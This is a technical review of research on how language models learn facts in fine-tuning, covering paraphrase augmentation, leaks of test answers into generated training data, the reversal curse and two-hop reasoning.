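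Two of the earlier studies with conflicting results on paraphrases fit this pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96 and found that paraphrases helped, while Hoyeon Chang and colleagues used a batch size of 2,048 and found that paraphrases harmed factual learning.

This explanation overlaps with the one about names, because a model that has overfitted to a document relies too much on its exact wording. But if overfitting is the main problem, an experimenter could add unrelated text instead of paraphrases, which would avoid the risk of leaks. Unrelated text is less likely to help when another attribute always precedes the answer, as in the paired biographies, because it would leave that cue unchanged.

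### Which words go together

A model that can recall an attribute from a name may still be unable to reason with it. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that plain statements mostly teach a model which words occur together, even when the statements vary. A model that has learned that "Brask" tends to appear with "Halden Observatory" can answer a direct question about where the observatory stands, but on their view it has not learned the fact in a form it can use in reasoning.

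Zhang and colleagues invented 20 countries, each with a capital city, and gave each city an animal that it is famous for. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. They then fine-tuned models on one of two kinds of text:

- *Narrative* text states each fact directly, in ten wordings. Some put the country first and others the city.
- *Referencing* text mentions the correct city alongside randomly chosen ones, so that no city stands out as the country's partner. In one template, each of four cities has a colour, and the passage ends by giving the colour of Andoria's capital. Two other templates are multiple-choice questions whose answer is a letter.

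The passage doesn't identify the capital, so to predict the colour at the end, the model has to recall that the capital is Copperton and then look up Copperton's colour.

The two-hop question was which animal a country's capital is famous for. Models trained on either kind of text answered direct questions almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the two-hop questions differed greatly depending on which kind they were trained on.

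| Model | Direct questions, narrative | Direct questions, referencing | Two-hop questions, narrative | Two-hop questions, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 38.8% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 100% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 95.0% | 36.2% | 81.2% |

The difference was smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia. LLaMA 3 8B correctly answered 61.3% of multi-hop questions after training on direct statements and 74.6% after training on referencing text.

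Zhang and colleagues tested their claim about co-occurrence with two ratios. For Andoria, they are

comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(another city | "The capital city of Andoria is"),

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not").

A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both the comparison ratio and the negation ratio. After narrative training, the comparison ratio was high but the negation ratio was close to 1, so the models were about as likely to continue with "Copperton" when the sentence denied the fact as when it stated it. After referencing training, both ratios were high.

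The negation result is less decisive than it looks. One of the ten narrative wordings, "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", differs from the negated prompt only by the word "not". A model could have memorised that sentence so strongly that adding "not" made little difference, whatever else it had learned about Andoria.

The two-hop results are harder to dismiss, but they don't show that co-occurrence is the cause. Referencing text removes the co-occurrence, but it also gives the model practice in silently recalling a fact and using it to work out something else, as two-hop questions require. Feng and colleagues' experiments with invented relations also suggest that this kind of practice matters. The multiple-choice templates may have helped too, as questions did when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed them with biographies. But unfamiliarity with questions can't fully explain why the narrative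 models failed, because they answered every direct question correctly and each test prompt included five worked examples.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that left the text unchanged. Zhang and colleagues reset parts of the fine-tuned models to their original weights and found that the lower third of the layers controlled performance on reasoning tasks. After narrative training, the middle layers controlled the direct answers. The researchers reasoned that word associations in the upper layers had minimized the training error, leaving the lower layers nothing more to learn. To test this, they trained LLaMA 3 8B on the narrative text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers, and trained it again on the same text. Two-hop accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, which supports their explanation but falls far short of the 92.5% reached by training on referencing text.

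The claim that usable facts are stored only in the lower layers is probably too general. When Feng and colleagues tested inferences about mayors, in which the new fact was the second step, the inferences relied on the last 8 of the model's 32 layers. A model may therefore need to store a fact in different layers depending on which step of an inference uses it.

*Rewriting History* (2025) supports part of the co-occurrence account. In its experiment, documents in a model's training batches were changed and the model was retrained. Adding documents that mention both entities of a fact improved accuracy on that fact in every case, though the results also suggest that other documents contribute. Co-occurrence is therefore a cause of factual recall, as Zhang and colleagues accept. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can reason with what it learns this way.

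Zhang and colleagues' results also limit what the explanation based on names can account for. Allen-Zhu and Li asked only for attributes that the biographies stated, and a model can answer such questions with just a strong association between the name and the attribute. A model trained on varied wordings can learn to recall the right answer from a name and still be unable to use that answer as a step towards another one.

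### Could added content explain the benefit?

When a language model writes the paraphrases, it may also add content, which could account for part of the benefit. This may have happened in the chatbot study, where some rewordings added information, and with the biographies Llama wrote, which contained extra details. One biography gave a person the title of vice president, and another linked an employer to its city in one sentence about the person moving there for the job.

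Added content can't explain the results with template-written biographies, because the program that wrote them had no other information to add. The clearest case is the 70% accuracy from five shuffled versions, which all contained the same six sentences. Added content also can't explain why reworded biographies of celebrities helped the model answer questions about other people, whose own biographies stayed the same.

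These results all concern recall, and the evidence for inference is much weaker. Resetting the upper layers improved two-hop answers without any new text, so content isn't the only thing that matters, but that experiment didn't vary the wording. Referencing text can't have succeeded by leaking conclusions, because each passage dealt with one fact and none stated which animal belonged to which country. However, the referencing text differs from the narrative text in much more than wording.

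Lee and colleagues checked whether test answers had leaked into the blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages that had improved inference more than paraphrases did. The phrases the model had to supply in the test appeared less often in these texts than in the source documents or the paraphrases. Simple copying is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a search for exact phrases misses conclusions stated in other words, and a textbook chapter may well spell out the reasoning being tested.

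If model-written paraphrases improve performance on an inference test, researchers can't tell from the improvement alone whether the wording or the content caused it. To separate the two, they need a comparison in which the training data leaves out the tested conclusions. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* includes such a control, which used varied recall and paraphrase prompts but no worked applications of the fact.

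## What can generated paraphrases add to the training data?

A generated paraphrase can differ from a strict paraphrase in six ways that matter for a test. The table gives an example of each from the observatory case. In that case, the reversal question is "Who directs the Halden Observatory?" and the two-hop question is "Which town is Orla Venn's observatory in?"

| Addition | Example | Reversal question | Two-hop question |
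|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed order | "The Halden Observatory has Orla Venn as its director" | leak | no leak |
| Two facts merged | "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory, which stands in Brask" | no leak | leak |
| Target conclusion stated | "The observatory that Orla Venn directs is in Brask" | no leak | leak |
| Worked use of the facts | "To meet Orla Venn at her observatory, a reporter took the train to Brask" | no leak | leak |
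| Question with its answer | "What does Orla Venn direct? The Halden Observatory." | no leak | no leak |
| Background knowledge | "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory, where astronomers study the stars" | no leak | no leak |

In a reversal test, a reversed sentence states the conclusion being tested. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) found that training on reversed text can reduce or even remove the reversal curse. Reversing the fact about the town does no harm here, because "Brask is home to the Halden Observatory" would spoil only a question that starts from Brask, such as which observatory stands there.

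The order of the names in a merged sentence may also affect how much it spoils the test. "In Brask, Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory" trains the model to predict Venn's name after "Brask", but answering the two-hop question requires predicting "Brask" after her name. If the reversal curse applies, this sentence should help the model less than the merged sentence in the table. It still counts as a leak because it places Venn's observatory in Brask.

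A paraphrase that shows a fact being used can also spoil a test of whether the model can apply that single fact. For example, a test question might be whether a vessel made of Zorvathine, the invented metal that melts below −10 °C, would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A story about a Zorvathine spoon that melts in a freezer doesn't mention nitrogen, but it shows the model what happens when a Zorvathine object gets cold, which is most of what the question tests.

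The question-and-answer pair in the table leaks neither answer, but a pair such as "Who directs the Halden Observatory? Orla Venn." would give away the reversal answer. Even the pair in the table teaches the model both the fact and how to retrieve facts when it sees a question. Jang and colleagues found that a model can learn this skill separately from the facts and reuse it for other facts. A few pairs about Venn could therefore help the model answer questions about other directors it has seen only in statements. This would spoil a test of whether a model trained only on statements can answer questions, even for facts with no pair of their own.

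Background knowledge is usually harmless when the facts are invented. The Halden Observatory wasn't in the paraphrasing model's training data, so the model can only add what is true of observatories in general or make something up. The detail about astronomers would matter only if a test question were about the kind of work Venn's staff do.

Keeping the two facts in separate prompts doesn't stop paraphrases from leaking the answer when one of the facts is real. Suppose the invented fact is that Orla Venn directs the Griffith Observatory, which is real, and the two-hop question asks which city she works in. Given only the invented fact, the paraphrasing model can still write "Orla Venn directs the Griffith Observatory in Los Angeles", because the observatory's location was in its own training data.

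### German before Pangolin

Whether a reversed sentence spoils the test depends on which part of the fact the test prompt gives. In the chatbot study, "The Pangolin AI replies in German" was reworded as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". This was safe because the test prompt named Pangolin, but it would have been a leak in a test that started from German.

Rewordings that present a fact's parts in the wrong order can also make a model fail. If all 300 rewordings had put German first, the model would have had no training in going from Pangolin to German, and would probably have done badly because of the reversal curse. The researchers might then have concluded that the model couldn't act on a description, when it had only learned to go from German to Pangolin.

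Order also matters in the two-hop version of the test, where Berglund and colleagues referred to Pangolin only by an alias, such as "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". The model has to link this alias to Pangolin, and Pangolin to German. To teach the first link, the researchers added 200 documents per chatbot that connect its name to two aliases but don't mention its task.

The researchers give two sample documents for Pangolin, and both mention the 64k context window before the name "Pangolin", which is the order required for the test prompt. The other alias, the company name Latent, comes after "Pangolin" in one document and before it in the other. A prompt about Latent's assistant would therefore depend on a link that only one of the documents trains in the right direction.

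Documents can put the alias first without leaking the answer, because the model is supposed to learn which chatbot the alias refers to and must still work out the German reply. But mixed orders make a low score harder to interpret. The best model scored 9% on the two-hop test. Unless most documents put the alias first, some failures may have come from links learned in the wrong direction rather than from an inability to combine facts.

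The two-hop training data also included worked examples of the inference, but only for three other chatbots. In one, a chatbot called Barracuda answers a user in French after a written "thinking" step that goes from its alias to its name and from its name to speaking French. These examples give the model practice in the two-step inference without revealing anything about Pangolin. A correct answer about Pangolin therefore shows that the model can apply a practised pattern to new facts, which is a weaker result than making the inference without having seen examples of it.

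### How prompts produce additions

The prompt that produced "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" encouraged changes of this kind. Berglund and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 30 "much more varied sentences" at a time, telling it to vary the phrasing and writing style and make the sentences sufficiently different from a few handwritten examples. Each sentence had to include certain phrases, such as "German", and the researchers filtered out any that lacked one. The prompt didn't specify an order for the phrases or rule out new information.

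The same prompt and filter would allow most of the additions in the table. If the required phrases were "Orla Venn" and "Halden Observatory", the reversed sentence and the merged sentence would both pass. Asking for more variety probably makes such additions more likely, because a short fact can be reworded in only a limited number of ways. Venn can direct, run, head or lead the observatory, but after a few dozen sentences like these, the easiest ways to write something different are to change the order or add a detail.

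Additions like these can be useful when the goal is for the model to know the fact. Berglund and colleagues suggest that, because of the reversal curse, training data may need rewordings that shuffle the order of items. But such rewordings would ruin a reversal test.

Templates give the experimenter more control. For their invented celebrities, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in sentence templates that fixed the order of the name and the description. One template starts with "Known for being" and the description, then gives the name, and ends with a harmless added detail, "now enjoys a quiet life".

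Putting several facts in one prompt leads to merged sentences. If the experimenter lists both observatory facts and asks for varied sentences about Orla Venn, a fluent writer will naturally mention the town in some of them. Similarly, both sample alias documents in the chatbot study mention Latent and the 64k context window together. This was harmless because the test asked for neither. But if another test had asked how long a context window Latent's assistant has, the model could have answered directly from these documents, without going from Latent to Pangolin and from Pangolin to its context window as intended.

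Long documents tend to contain unrequested reversals because the writer has to refer back to the subject. For example, a document might begin "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory" and continue "As director of the Halden Observatory, Venn often gives talks in schools". The first sentence is a strict paraphrase, but the second puts her name after the observatory, which reveals the answer to the reversal test. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem in the celebrity experiment by making every training document one short sentence, and they never put facts about different celebrities in the same document. A long document also needs more material, which the paraphrasing model has to take from other facts in the prompt or from its own knowledge.

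Even very short documents can contain additions if the prompt invites them. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, GPT-5.5-mini wrote documents that "state or imply" an invented fact and average about 20 tokens. Implying a fact means describing something from which a reader could infer it, such as "Orla Venn signed off the Halden Observatory's budget". This will often be a consequence of the fact, and an inference test may require the model to work out that same consequence.

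One of the invented facts in that study is that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. A generated document calls it "the celery-stalk derived spice" and adds that a little goes a long way in soups and stews. The test question is whether Arqous comes from the stalks of celery, carrots, parsley or spinach, so the added detail doesn't help the model answer it. That detail would leak the answer if the test were whether the model could infer which dishes a cook might use Arqous in. The study instead measured how well a model recalls a fact in one language after reading it in another, so the documents are supposed to contain the answer.

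### What studies call a paraphrase

A study may describe its training data as paraphrases even if the data contains several of these additions. In their abstract, O'Neill and colleagues say that they trained on "24 factual restatements" of each fact. Their methods section calls these paraphrases and lists four types:

- rewordings of the fact
- questions about the fact, with answers
- a consequence of the fact in some scenario
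- contrasts between the fact and the common knowledge it contradicts.

Only the rewordings can be strict paraphrases. The other training examples resemble some of the test questions. A contrast for Zorvathine might explain that most metals melt when heated, but this one melts when cooled. One test question asks how Zorvathine responds to cooling, "unlike an ordinary metal", so the contrast comes close to answering it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training examples and the test questions in separate calls, so it couldn't copy a question into the training data. But a model asked twice for a consequence of the same fact could easily generate the same one both times. The control without worked applications addresses this concern.

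The cross-lingual study also uses "paraphrase" loosely. Its main text says that the documents "paraphrase the same underlying knowledge", and only the appendix explains that some of them merely imply it.

In other research, "paraphrase augmentation" can mean a different procedure. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, studied how the variety of generated text affects fine-tuning. In their "paraphrasing-based augmentation", a language model writes new questions and answers about a long text, and the researchers replace some of these with rewordings of other questions. More paraphrasing makes the data less varied, because each reworded question takes the place of a new one. They weren't testing whether a model could draw conclusions from invented facts, so the new questions didn't spoil their experiment. Someone who used this method in a fact-learning experiment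 would be adding question-and-answer pairs but calling them paraphrases.

To find out what a model actually trained on, a reader therefore needs the generation prompt and some sample outputs.

### How likely is at least one leak?

If each paraphrase of a fact has a 1% chance of containing a leak, the chance of at least one leak among *n* paraphrases is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This assumes that a leak in one paraphrase doesn't make a leak in another any more or less likely.

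If 1% of paraphrases leak, the 30 that Berglund and colleagues used for each celebrity fact would have about a 26% chance of including at least one leak. For the 300 paraphrases of each chatbot description, the chance would be about 95%. The 1% is only an illustration, and the true rate in either dataset could be much lower. But to keep the chance of any leak among 300 paraphrases below 5%, no more than about one paraphrase in 5,800 can leak.

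These figures are for a single fact. In an experiment with 30 facts and 30 paraphrases of each, about eight of the facts would have at least one leak.

A single leak may not spoil the test for that fact. If 1% of paraphrases leak, a fact with 300 paraphrases has three leaks on average, which may be too few to teach the model much. In the cross-lingual study, a small model's accuracy on an invented fact rose quickly over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. That was during pretraining, and fine-tuning may need far fewer exposures. Still, the result suggests that the number of leaks matters, as well as whether there are any.

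The independence assumption can be most misleading about the number of leaks. If the prompt for the fact about Venn also mentions Brask, every paraphrase written from that prompt is more likely to leak, so finding one leak is a reason to expect others. In an extreme case, one prompt in 100 produces a leak every time and the other 99 never do. The overall rate is still 1%, but only 1% of facts have any leaks, whether each fact has 30 paraphrases or 300, and every paraphrase of those facts contains one. The formula would therefore overestimate how many facts are affected and greatly underestimate how much leaked text the affected facts have.

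Leaks may also cluster within a reply. ChatGPT wrote the chatbot sentences 30 at a time, so 300 sentences required at least ten replies. If 1% of replies leaked in all 30 sentences and the rest were clean, the chance of any leak in ten replies would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, but each bad reply would add 30 leaks.

The leak rate is also likely to depend on the prompt, so a rate that is low with one prompt may not stay low with another. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset of 191,817 claims, each restated in five styles. A language model checked whether each restatement kept the original's main assertion. Only 2.8% of the restatements in an authoritative style failed this check, compared with 19.2% of those that presented the claim as a consensus view. The check explicitly allowed added information, so a merged sentence could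 have passed, and these failure rates are therefore not leak rates. But the claims were the same in every style, so changing the requested style was enough to make failures almost seven times as common.

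## How do reversed sentences affect tests of the reversal curse?

A reversed paraphrase in the training data shows the model the answer to a reversal test, so the result depends on how strictly the experimenter controlled word order in the training sentences. Berglund and colleagues controlled it very strictly when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities.

### Fixed order in the celebrity experiment

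They used three sets of 30 celebrities, with one description for each celebrity:

- In the name-first set, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact has 30 paraphrases.
- In the description-first set, the description always comes first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact again has 30 paraphrases.
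- In the both-orders set, each fact has 30 sentences in one order and 30 in the other, all in separate documents.

Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3-175B on all 3,600 sentences, then tested it on the name-first and description-first celebrities, using questions and sentence openings that were not in the training data. They included the both-orders set so that the model could learn that facts of this kind often appear in both orders.

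| Training order | Questions in the trained direction | Questions in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The scores in the trained direction show that the model had learned many of the facts. The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. The two sets also act as controls for each other. A reversed question about a name-first celebrity asks for a name, and the model was very good at producing names when the descriptions had come first in training. The questions had the same form in both cases, so the order of the training sentences is the obvious explanation for the difference.

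This comparison works only because every paraphrase kept the original order. Suppose that a few of the 30 sentences about Daphne Barrington had started with the work she directed, and that the model had then answered 20% of the reversed questions. Nobody could tell from the score whether the model could reverse some facts or had partly learned the reversed sentences.

A model that scores 0% could still have partial knowledge, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three at each of four model sizes. In 11 of the runs, the random name was slightly more probable on average.

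More paraphrases in the same order didn't help the model answer reversed questions either. With 100 facts per set and 100 paraphrases of each fact, a smaller GPT-3 model named 99.9% of the description-first celebrities from their descriptions but scored 0.0% on reversed questions about both sets.

### Reversed sentences about other facts

Training a model on reversed sentences about some facts seems to do little to help it reverse others. GPT-3 saw 30 facts stated both ways in the both-orders set, but its accuracy in the reverse direction stayed at zero for the other celebrities. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on 1,100 instructions that gave the answer before the question. For 1,000 of these pairs, the training data also showed the question followed by its answer. Accuracy on the remaining 100 questions stayed below 7%, compared with more than 80% when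 the instructions put the question first.

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* describes a simplified version of the problem that uses pairs of code words instead of people. The training data contained every pair in one direction and half of them in the other direction too. With ordinary training, accuracy was 0% on the reversed pairs left out of the data.

Training on reversed sentences usually doesn't help a model reverse other facts. Wu and colleagues' mother-and-child pairs are an exception, because training on some of them in reverse helped the model reverse some of the others.

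Average scores are misleading when the training data includes reversed paraphrases of only some facts. If 10 of 30 facts have reversed paraphrases, and the model correctly answers the reversed questions for those 10 and no others, its average is 33%. That looks like a weak general ability to reverse facts. Separate scores for each fact would show that the model could answer reversed questions only about facts it had seen in reversed form during training.

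### Shuffled sentences, swapped entities and reversed words

Several operations change the order of a text, but only some help with a reversal test. The table shows four of them applied either to a short profile, "Orla Venn grew up in Tolm. She directs the Halden Observatory", or to the single fact that Venn directs the observatory.

| Operation | Result | Does it train the model to produce "Orla Venn" after "Halden Observatory"? |
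|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory. She grew up in Tolm." | No |
| Swap the entities | "The Halden Observatory is directed by Orla Venn" | Yes |
| Reverse all the words | "Observatory Halden the directs Venn Orla" | Only with both names backwards |
| Reverse the words but keep names intact | "Halden Observatory the directs Orla Venn" | Yes |

Allen-Zhu and Li found that shuffling the sentences of a biography greatly improved forward recall. In a companion study, they used the same invented biographies to test reverse lookup, giving the model some or all of a person's six attributes and asking for the person's first or full name. They trained the model on such questions for half of the people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero even on the easiest questions, which gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name.

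Using five reworded and shuffled biographies per person made no difference, and neither did using larger models trained on biographies of up to five million people, with more than 15 billion possible versions of each biography. These biographies always start with the person's name, however much the wording and sentence order vary.

One of the datasets repeats the full name at the start of every sentence, as in "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory. Orla Venn grew up in Tolm." Reverse lookup still failed, even though the second mention of the name comes after the observatory, as it does in the test. This is probably because the model can predict the second "Orla Venn" by copying the first, so training does little to link the observatory to her name. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li put an attribute before the first mention of the name, as in "This person directs the Halden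 Observatory. Orla Venn grew up in Tolm."

This suggests that some reversed sentences are weaker leaks than they appear. When a long document refers back to Venn with "As director of the Halden Observatory, Venn often gives talks in schools", the model can predict her name by copying it from an earlier sentence. The same sentence would be a more serious leak in a document of its own. It still makes sense to remove it from both kinds of document, because Allen-Zhu and Li's repeated names always came at the start of a sentence, and they didn't test sentences where the description comes before the name.

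### Adding reversed text on purpose

Reversed text can be useful outside a reversal test. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* doubles the training data by adding a mechanically reversed copy of every text. The researchers tried reversing the order of tokens, of words, of words with names kept intact, and of randomly cut segments.

None of these is the same as writing a passive sentence. The researchers argue that the model can detect from the odd syntax of "Halden Observatory the directs Orla Venn" that the text runs backwards, even though it seems to state the relation the wrong way round. They compare reversed text to a second language. The model still learns to predict Venn's name after the observatory's, and it has to carry this over to ordinary English.

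They tested the method on data like the invented celebrities, using Llama-2 7B. The table gives its accuracy on reversed questions.

| Fine-tuning text | Name-first facts | Description-first facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With a reversed copy that keeps names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With a reversed copy in random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy in the trained direction hardly changed. The 6.0% result shows that reversed text helps only if the answer stays readable. When a fact is written with the description first, the answer to the reversed question is the description. Reversing the text while keeping names intact preserves "Uriah Hawthorne" but scrambles the description of him.

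The same effect is clearer with the invented biographies. When the question supplied all six attributes, a model trained with word-by-word reversal, which puts the last name first, gave the right last name 99.3% of the time but the right full name 0.0% of the time. A model trained with reversal that kept names intact gave the right full name 99.0% of the time.

No form of reversal helped the model find a person from a birth date alone. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the attributes, so the model apparently learns to produce the name from all of them together. Unwanted cues cause the same problem in forward recall.

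These results support the view that models fail because one direction is missing from the training data, since adding it often removed the failure. They don't show that a model can infer the reverse of a fact, because the reversed copy contains every fact in the test.

### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, claim to break the curse without training on reversed facts. They paired real first names at random to make 100 couples and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on questions and answers about them. For a couple called Alice and Bob, the successful recipe contained:

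- "The name of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice"
- "The name of Bob is?", with the answer "Bob".

The test questions had the form "The wife of Bob is?", and the model answered about 50% of them correctly. It scored about zero after training on the forward facts alone.

In their abstract, Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with "The name of Alice is Alice", which does not mention the marriage. With that sentence in the training data, the model never learned to answer the reversed questions. It succeeded only after they replaced the sentence with the one about the wife of Alice's husband.

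The replacement comes close to stating the target conclusion. It contains the correct answer and the relation from the test question, and it refers to Bob as "Alice's husband". Anyone who knows that Alice's husband is Bob can substitute his name to get "The wife of Bob is Alice". The other two questions encourage the model to make this substitution, because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both lead to the answer "Bob".

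The model still has to make the substitution. No training question about Bob has the answer "Alice", and the test question doesn't contain her name, so the model can't get the right answer by copying. Early in training it tried to, and almost always answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Later it named the right wife for about half of the couples, which takes real inference, though much less than reversing a fact unaided. The recipe is best described as a partial leak, because it trains the right relation and the right answer for every couple in the test, but from a description of Bob instead of his name.

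Ma and colleagues argue that the added sentences contain no new information about the couples, which is logically correct if each husband has one wife. But such sentences can still train a model to give a particular answer to a particular kind of question. Ma and colleagues could have checked whether the model had learned to reverse marriages in general by leaving out the "wife" sentence for half of the couples and testing the model on those couples.

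They also argue from theory that the plain identity sentences should work, at least in a one-layer model. A simplified version needs only four weights for each couple, one for each link from a name in the question to a name in the answer. Many sets of weights fit the training data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends in this model towards the set with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values. Let *x* be the weight from Bob to Alice, which the reversed question needs.

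The forward fact requires a weight of at least 1 from Alice to Bob. If the two identity weights are zero, the norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest when *x* = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. The identity sentences require weights of at least 1 from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob as well. With all three of these weights at 1, the norm becomes

√(3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|),

which falls from about 2.24 at *x* = 0 to its minimum of 2 at *x* = 1. The most economical way to store the other three links also creates the link from Bob to Alice.

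If this happened in a real language model, it would be reversal without a leak. But the proof assumes that each name is a single unit and that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". The 1-billion-parameter model failed with the plain sentences. Even with the rewritten ones, accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers but about 10% when they were three tokens long. Accuracy also varied between 12% and 55% depending on the weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights during training. Ma and colleagues kept all the sentences about a couple in the same batch, so ordinary shuffled training may give a different result.

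### Passing a reversal test by forward recall

A model can pass some reversal tests without any reversed training text if the test format lets it use the trained direction. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* describes an experiment that used the name-first and description-first celebrities but not the both-orders set. After training on name-first facts, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct scored 2.7 out of 100 when it had to produce a name from a description. But when it had four options, it chose the right name 78.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

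The researchers take this as evidence that the model understands that the name and the description refer to the same person. They may be right, but the model can also answer by recalling a description from each name in the options, which is the direction it trained on, and picking the name whose description matches. When the researchers asked four models to write down a relevant fact before answering, between 82% and 97% of the facts for these questions began with a name.

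Results for the description-first facts fit the same explanation. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct scored 86.1 when it produced a name from a description, as in training, but chose the right name from four options only 31.4% of the time. If it starts from the names in the options, it has to recall descriptions from names, which it was never trained to do. A multiple-choice test can therefore measure recall in the opposite direction from the one it appears to measure.

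Chain of thought can also get around the reversal curse. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could often identify the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with the new number. Verse numbers appear both before and after verses online, so the training data probably contains both orders this method needs, verse then number and number then verse.

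The training method also affects the results. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. The results on fixed order therefore apply most clearly to models trained only to predict the next word.

### When the training text contains both orders

Suppose a model trained on unrestricted paraphrases of "Orla Venn directs the Halden Observatory" correctly answers who directs the observatory. This doesn't refute the reversal curse, because the paraphrases very likely included some passive sentences, which put the observatory before Venn. A counterexample would need training text that always mentions Venn before the observatory.

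The celebrity experiment also doesn't show that models trained on ordinary text fail most reversed questions. People state well-known facts in both orders, and Berglund and colleagues note that this may hide the curse in practice. A model that has read both "Paris is the capital of France" and "the capital of France is Paris" can answer questions in either direction without reversing a fact. Users would then have no reason to notice that it may be as unable to reverse facts as the fine-tuned GPT-3.

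The reversal curse should show up where ordinary text states facts more often in one direction than the other. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though they gave credit if any of ten attempts succeeded. They suspect that the training data mentions the celebrity first more often than the parent, but call the evidence tentative because they couldn't inspect that data. GPT-4 may also have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without such training showed the same pattern.

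The order of sentences in a novel is much more fixed. In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, and it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

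## What is left to infer when facts are combined or conclusions written out?

Text that brings the two facts together is a more serious problem for a two-hop test than reversed sentences, which do little harm. Balesni and colleagues measured what models can do when the training data keeps the facts strictly apart, and how that changes when it doesn't.

### Two facts in separate documents

They invented 693 groups, each of two people and a city. In one group, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks in which city Russ's spouse was born, so Hay is the bridge entity. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, generated from fixed templates, not by a language model. Sample sentences such as "Russ calls Hay their spouse" and "The city which saw the birth of Hay is Showing" keep the entities in the order the test needs and add no other information.

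For 450 of the groups, the training data also contained the two-hop question and its answer, with and without a chain of thought, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, it contained only the two separate facts, and the researchers saved the two-hop questions for the test. The training data therefore contained hundreds of two-hop conclusions, but none about a group in the test.

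Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the resulting 68,580 questions and answers. All four models recalled the separate facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without a chain of thought, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers also compared the loss (a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model) on the right answers with the loss on answers shuffled between questions. The two were almost the same throughout training, so these models didn't give the right city a noticeably higher probability than a wrong one.

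The models had seen the recall questions in training, so good scores on them don't prove that the models could retrieve the facts when questions were worded differently. The chain-of-thought results are better evidence, because to write that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, a model has to retrieve both facts in response to a question it has never seen. The paraphrases had apparently made the facts retrievable from new wordings, but the models couldn't combine the facts without writing them out.

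A model may fail to combine two facts because of where it stores them. It processes a prompt through its layers in a fixed order, so it can chain two facts in one pass only if it stores the first in an earlier layer than the second. Balesni and colleagues point out that about half the pairs should be in the right order by chance, so accuracy would be around 50% if this were the only obstacle. They also forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into the layers above, but the model still failed to combine them.

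### Both facts in one document

The researchers then put both facts about a group into the same training document, always stating the marriage before the birthplace, and left the rest of the experiment unchanged. Llama 3 8B now answered some of the two-hop questions without a chain of thought.

In their abstract, Balesni and colleagues describe this as successful two-hop reasoning. Later they offer a less flattering explanation, which they call speculation: training on both facts together may make Russ "directly predictive" of Showing. We can see how from the probabilities that each kind of document trains. Separate documents train the model to raise

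P(Hay | Russ) and P(Showing | Hay),

and Russ's name never comes before Showing. When both facts are in one document, the model predicts the city from everything before it, which means that training raises

P(Showing | Russ, Hay).

Both names come before the city every time, and either is enough to predict it, so training need not make the model rely on Hay's name rather than Russ's. The extra cues in Orla Venn's profile, such as her home town, were useless in the test because the question left them out. Here, the question includes the extra cue, Russ, and leaves out Hay, so a model that has linked Russ to Showing can answer without retrieving Hay.

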